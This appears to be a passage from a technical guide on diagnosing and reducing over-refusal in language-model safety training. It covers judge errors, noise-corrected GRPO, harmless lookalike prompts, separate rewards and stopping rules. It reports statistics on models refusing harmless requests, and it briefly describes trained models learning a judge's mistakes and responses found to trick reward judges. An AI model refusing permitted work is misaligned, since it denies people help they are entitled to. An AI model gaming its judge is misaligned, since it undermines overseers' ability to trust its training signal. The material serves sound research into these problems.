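| Everyone | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Admitted | 899,100 | 10 | 0.001% |
| Not admitted | 99,900 | 990 | 1.0% |

If a miss is 2,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, refusing is the better choice whenever the chance of harm is above 0.05%. Without verification, the company should therefore refuse everyone, including 999,000 honest people. Verification lets it answer the people it admits and refuse only the rest.

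Verification also makes the remaining public riskier on average. At a cost ratio of 500, the threshold is 0.2%, and the company would answer everyone if it had no verification programme. Once most honest researchers have moved to the vetted service, malicious people make up 1% of the rest, which is above the threshold, so the company would refuse them all. The 99,900 honest people who were not admitted, perhaps because they are students or work alone, would lose access.

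The ten malicious people who get through could do more harm than ten malicious users of a standard model, because their model has fewer safeguards. Someone could also steal a verified account. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, so it may be able to detect misuse afterwards. The programmes have grown slowly. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the first participants had enrolled in a life-science programme the company was setting up with the US government, and that other biologists still had to use its Opus models.

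Anthropic can treat the two groups differently because most of the restriction is in the filters. If training had taught the shared model to refuse toxicology questions, Mythos users would get those refusals too.

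## Finding and correcting the cause of bad refusals

When a model seems to refuse harmless requests after training, the developer has to find the cause before changing anything. A more accurate judge won't help if the existing one was right and the reward favoured refusals anyway. If the model actually answered and the refusal detector misclassified the response as a refusal, nothing in the training needs fixing.

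### Four checks, in order

The developer first takes the harmless test requests that the detector marked as refused, switches off the filter and any standing instructions, and sends each one to the model several times. People then read the responses and check each request against the written policy again, because a few requests labeled harmless usually turn out to be harmful.

Next, the developer runs the harm judge on the confirmed refusals, with the same instructions and threshold as in training. A request judge needs only the request. For a response judge, the developer also collects good answers and scores them alongside the refusals. These answers can be written by people or sampled from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that still answered. The developer should also compute the whole reward, including helpfulness, because a refusal can outscore a good answer even without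 a false positive.

This check needs a comparison group of similar harmless requests that the model answers. If the judge flags 40% of the refused requests and 38% of the answered ones, its verdicts explain almost nothing about the refusals. They probably explain a good deal if it flags only 4% of the answered requests.

The developer then compares checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. If the model already refused a request after fine-tuning, the cause is probably in the fine-tuning examples, and reinforcement learning failed to remove the refusal. If the refusal first appears during reinforcement learning, the reward is more likely the cause. The developer again needs to sample several responses to each request from each checkpoint.

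The last check is to look up similar training prompts. The judge never scored the test requests during training, so if it flags one of them, that only suggests it flagged similar training prompts. For each refused request, the developer can find the 20 training prompts closest in meaning, count how many the judge flagged, and have people label them. If the flagged prompts are harmless, wrong labels probably caused the refusal; if they are harmful, the model has probably overgeneralized from correct labels.

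This evidence is all circumstantial. To confirm a cause, the developer has to correct it for one group of prompts, retrain with several random seeds, and check whether refusals fall only in that group.

### Sorting 400 suspected refusals

In a hypothetical example, a detector marks 400 of 10,000 responses to harmless requests as refusals, and the developer assigns a cause to each one.

| What the checks find | Cause | Requests | Already refused before reinforcement learning |
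|---|---|---|---|
| The model had answered | Detector error | 60 | none |
| The judge flags the request and harmless training prompts like it | Judge error | 150 | 30 |
| The judge passes the request, but a refusal outscores a good answer | Reward imbalance | 70 | 10 |
| The reward favours the answer, but the judge flagged similar training prompts | Spread from similar prompts | 120 | 80 |

The model actually refused 340 requests, so its over-refusal rate is 3.4% rather than 4%, not counting any refusals the detector missed. Suppose that 45 of the 120 cases of spread resemble harmless training prompts that the judge wrongly flagged, and the other 75 resemble harmful ones that it rightly flagged. Better labels could fix about 195 of the 340 refusals, or 57%. The other 145 would remain even with a perfect judge. Most of the spread existed before reinforcement learning, so the developer should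 check the fine-tuning data first.

A single refusal can have two causes. The judge may wrongly flag a request, and the reward for answering it may also be too low. The table counts such a request under judge error, and the reward problem appears only after the developer fixes the labels. The developer therefore has to repeat the diagnosis after each repair.

### Better judges and corrected labels

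Replacing an error-prone judge with a more accurate one may improve the trained model less than the gain in accuracy suggests. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics checker that classified answers far more accurately than a rule-based one, yet improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Another design in their survey sends an answer to a second checker only when the first rejects it. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower.

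A second judge can correct some mistaken flags by reviewing only the requests that the first judge flagged. Suppose a training set has 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts, and the first judge flags 9,500 of the harmful ones and 500 of the harmless ones. If the second judge upholds 97% of the correct flags and 40% of the mistaken ones, the number of harmless prompts flagged falls from 500 to 200, but the number of harmful prompts missed rises from 500 to 785. The second judge can't catch harmful prompts that the first judge missed, so people should check the flags it overturns in the most dangerous categories.

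Relabelling a cluster of similar prompts is more precise, but it is safer to read the whole cluster first than to rely on a sample. Suppose the judge flagged 300 prompts about stopping computer processes, and people read 50 and found 45 harmless. Relabelling all 300 on that evidence would probably mark about 30 harmful prompts as harmless, and training would then reward the model for answering them.

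### Why noise correction cannot replace relabelling

Correcting the reward arithmetically seems to take less work than correcting labels. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) developed a method for rewards of 0 or 1 that needs two error rates: the share of wrong responses that are rewarded (a) and the share of right responses that are not (d).

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) ÷ (1 − a − d)

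The divisor is Youden's index, J. If a is 10% and d is 20%, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. Right responses then receive an average reward of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or about 1, and wrong ones average about 0, as they would with an error-free checker. GRPO normally divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which would cancel the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either drop that division or divide by an estimate of the spread without checker errors.

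The researchers estimated how often a reward model rewards wrong answers and how often it denies reward to right ones. To do this, they set aside a fifth of a set of school mathematics problems, about 1,500, and deliberately corrupted half of the answers. One reward model rewarded 2% of wrong answers and denied reward to 39% of right ones. A small Llama model trained on that reward solved 59.2% of problems with the correction and 52.5% without it. On programming problems, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

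The method suits random errors because they weaken the reward signal by the same factor, J, on every prompt, and dividing by J restores it. The correction does little beyond this rescaling. In the version that doesn't divide by spread, subtracting the group's average leaves every advantage divided by J. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty but doesn't change which responses are favoured.

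Dividing the reward difference by the judge's overall J makes errors on particular requests worse. Suppose a judge has an overall J of 0.8 but flags 90% of harmless questions about stopping a process. On those questions, refusing earns 0.9 on average and answering earns 0.1. Dividing the difference of 0.8 by J increases it to 1. At β = 0.1, the log-odds of refusal would then rise by 10 instead of 8.

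Using that group's own J, which is −0.8, would reverse the push. But the method assumes that J is positive, and a developer who knows that the judge is wrong about 90% of a group can relabel that group instead. Measuring J for every group would also take many labelled examples. Estimating a J of 0.5 to within 10% takes about 3,500 of each kind, according to the bound in *Noise-corrected GRPO*.

Experiments support this pessimism. When Zhu and Kang trained on wrong answers taken from a model's own mistakes, existing improvements to the training algorithm did no better than basic GRPO. Gupta and Joshi found that one correction failed on such labels even when it used the true error rates, and that only rechecking the labels helped. These tests used mathematics and database queries, and nobody has tried noise correction on refusals. But a judge that always flags the same harmless question makes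 a similar error, so the correction would probably fail there too.

### Harmless lookalikes

When training on correctly labelled harmful prompts has made a model refuse harmless ones too, the training data needs harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect of adding such prompts. They sampled 64 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, and three guard models judged each response by majority vote. They kept the 2,388 prompts that drew both harmful and harmless responses, and paired each with one of the model's harmless responses to it. Then they fine-tuned the model on the half of these prompts that had most often drawn harmful responses.

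In a second run, the researchers alternated the same harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless ones written like jailbreaks, for example as elaborate role-play. They paired each harmless prompt with an answer from the model. In a third run, they used a random half of the harmful prompts plus the harmless ones.

| Fine-tuning data | Jailbreaks that drew harmful help | Harmless lookalikes refused | Ordinary harmless prompts refused |
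|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest harmful prompts | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest harmful prompts and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random harmful prompts and lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on the lookalikes removed more than half of the added over-refusal, but also about a third of the safety gain. On another set of harmful prompts, the model trained on random prompts and lookalikes gave harmful help 4.4% of the time, up from 3.2% before any fine-tuning. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, showed the same trade-off and still refused 66% of lookalikes after training on the hardest prompts and lookalikes. WildGuard both selected the lookalikes' training answers and counted refusals in the tests, so some of its mistakes may not show up in these figures.

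*FalseReject* provides 15,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, for use in training. Zhang and colleagues extracted people, objects and concepts from harmful prompts and had one language model write the new prompts around them. A second model judged whether each prompt was really harmless, and the first revised its prompts in response. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of several models refused it and a final check found it harmless. The training answers explain which reading of the prompt is safe, help with that reading, and warn about the unsafe one.

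*FalseReject* fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 examples from its own dataset of harmless prompts that look harmful. Adding these examples cut Llama-3-8B's outright refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 55% to 35%, and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 47% to 23%. Both models' refusals fell to about 1% on *FalseReject*'s own test prompts, but OR-Bench-Hard is the better guide because those test prompts were made by the same process as the training prompts.

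Safety on four test sets of harmful prompts stayed the same or improved slightly. However, the training answers resemble the safe partial answers that *FalseReject* counts as successes, so the model could score well while giving honest users less than they asked for.

Developers can also use lookalikes in reinforcement learning, with a reward that penalises refusing them. This works only if the model still answers often enough for the reward to reinforce an answer, so for the most persistent refusals developers should fine-tune on good answers first. Lookalikes built from the refused requests are likely to work best, as they did in the experiments on refusal triggers.

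### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

If refusals outscore good answers even though the judge is right, the reward has to change. Adding badly rated refusals to the reward model's data was enough to fix the OpenAI run that refused everything. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts throughout reinforcement learning. On harmful prompts, the reward is a safety score. On harmless ones, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores, so a safe but useless refusal loses reward.

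They apply an additional KL penalty, measured from the model before safety training, only to harmless prompts. That earlier model often helps with harmful prompts, so a penalty on those would pull the trained model back towards giving harmful help. It usually answers harmless prompts, so the penalty helps keep the trained model answering them.

The full method also trains the model on a safe example response to each harmful prompt and ignores the responses that carry the least training signal. With only these two parts, Qwen3-8B refused 14.4% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. The rate fell to 6.6% when the separate rewards were added, to 7.8% when the KL penalty was added instead, and to 1.2%, or three prompts, when both were added. But the model refused only 2.0% after ordinary GRPO in the same study, so the two additions mostly removed over-refusal that the rest of the method had caused.

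It is unclear how much they increased under-refusal. The study's average safety error combines three harmful test sets with XSTest, so a refusal rate of 14.4% on XSTest alone would make that average at least 3.6%, but the paper reports 2.36%. However, the complete method cut harmful responses on one set of jailbreaks from 38% to 2%.

This repair depends on sorting the prompts correctly. If the Python question is labeled harmful, a refusal gets full marks and no KL penalty protects the answer. Taking the minimum also lets a response judge's false positives lower the reward. Suppose a good answer scores 0.9 for usefulness and honesty, but the judge wrongly gives it 0.3 for safety. Its reward is 0.3, while a refusal that scores 1 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty gets 0.6. Separate rewards therefore don't remove the need to correct the labels first.

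### Rewards for the reasoning

Some models seem to recognise that a request is harmless but refuse it anyway. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, a developer can reward the reasoning as well as the answer. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses three rewards on harmless prompts: one for reasoning that identifies the request as harmless, one for an answer that follows from that reasoning, and one for an answer that is correct and helpful. Another language model, GPT-4o, assigns the scores, so they can be wrong in the same ways as any judge's, although the paper calls the rewards "verifiable".

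They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model with and without these rewards and the harmless *FalseReject* prompts they apply to. Adding both cut average over-refusal on three test sets from 47.7% to 22.3%. Before safety training, the rate was 4.7%, so they removed about three fifths of the over-refusal that safety training had added. Unsafe responses to harmful prompts rose from 1.0% to 4.0%.

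Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the mix of requests the model receives. If a million requests included 1,000 harmful ones and 50,000 harmless ones as sensitive as the test prompts, the change would, at these rates, prevent about 12,700 needless refusals and cause about 29 more harmful answers. It would then be worthwhile unless a harmful answer is more than about 430 times as bad as a needless refusal.

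Kim and Kumar take the unusual step of rewarding their model, SEAR, for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning. It earns this reward on harmful prompts, up to a cap, along with a separate reward for ending with a safe answer. On harmless prompts, it earns reward for being helpful. Working through the harmful reading of an ambiguous request is meant to help the model judge whether the user intends it, so that it doesn't refuse just because a word sounds alarming.

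The two rewards have to apply to separate parts of the response. When Kim and Kumar added them into one score for the whole response, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. With separate scores, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance, compared with 0.892 for training that rewarded only the safety of answers to harmful prompts.

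The combined measure is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates, and it does not show which error improved. A model that resists every attack but answers only 85% of harmless prompts would score 0.928, almost the same as SEAR. SEAR's reasoning can also contain the details its answer withholds, which is under-refusal too if users can read the reasoning, as they can with any open model.

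### Measuring the judge again during training

Every repair that relies on a response judge requires measuring the judge's error rate again as the model changes, because training removes the errors the judge catches and leaves those it misses. Suppose the starting model gives harmful help in 200 of 1,000 responses and the judge catches 180. After training, the model gives harmful help in 30 of 1,000, and the judge catches 12. The judge's miss rate has risen from 10% to 60%, although the judge hasn't changed. It would flag 1.2% of responses as harmful when the true figure is 3%.

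False positives can seem to disappear during training. If the judge flags good answers on some topic as harmful and the model learns to refuse that topic, few answers remain for the judge to flag. The developer should therefore also test the judge on good answers from an earlier checkpoint.

Gupta and Joshi give examples from other fields. One checker without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. In another study, a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria during training. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%.

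Their survey recommends measuring both error rates on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training. More frequent checks seem wise, because in one mathematics experiment they describe, five of ten runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses. A check every 50 steps would have given some warning.

Each check should also look for new ways to trick the judge. In the same line of research, retraining judges on known tricks cut the average number of wrongly rewarded responses from 655 to 42, but a new search found other tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

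### When to stop

Each repair can reduce one kind of refusal error but increase the other, so the developer should set a limit for both before starting. A checkpoint passes only if the upper end of the 95% interval for each error rate is below its limit. The next table applies this rule to an invented series of repairs. The test contains 1,000 harmless lookalikes and 1,000 harmful prompts. The limits are 5% for over-refusal and 2% for under-refusal, and the upper ends of the intervals are in brackets.

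| After | Over-refusal | Under-refusal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 12.0% (14.2%) | 0.8% (1.6%) | Continue |
| Corrected labels | 7.0% (8.8%) | 0.9% (1.7%) | Continue |
| Added lookalikes | 3.5% (4.8%) | 1.0% (1.8%) | Stop |
| More lookalikes | 2.0% (3.1%) | 2.4% (3.6%) | Reject |

A developer who looked only at over-refusal would have chosen the last model. Developers should set a limit on each error rate according to how much harm that error does. The most dangerous kinds of request need a stricter limit and a larger test of their own, because an average under-refusal rate of 1%, or ten failures in 1,000 requests, would not be reassuring if all ten were about biological weapons.

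People have to check the labels behind these figures, because the training judge would miss its own mistakes. The developer should also set aside some prompts until the end and require the chosen model to pass on those too, because trying many checkpoints on the same test makes it more likely that the chosen one scored well by chance.

Developers can use the same rule to stop a training run early. If the reward keeps rising while the human-checked rate of either error gets worse in two successive checks, the model is probably learning the judge's mistakes, and the developer should go back to the last checkpoint that passed. If no checkpoint meets both limits, repeating the same repair is unlikely to help. The developer needs a model that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or a policy that allows partial answers, as safe-completion training does.
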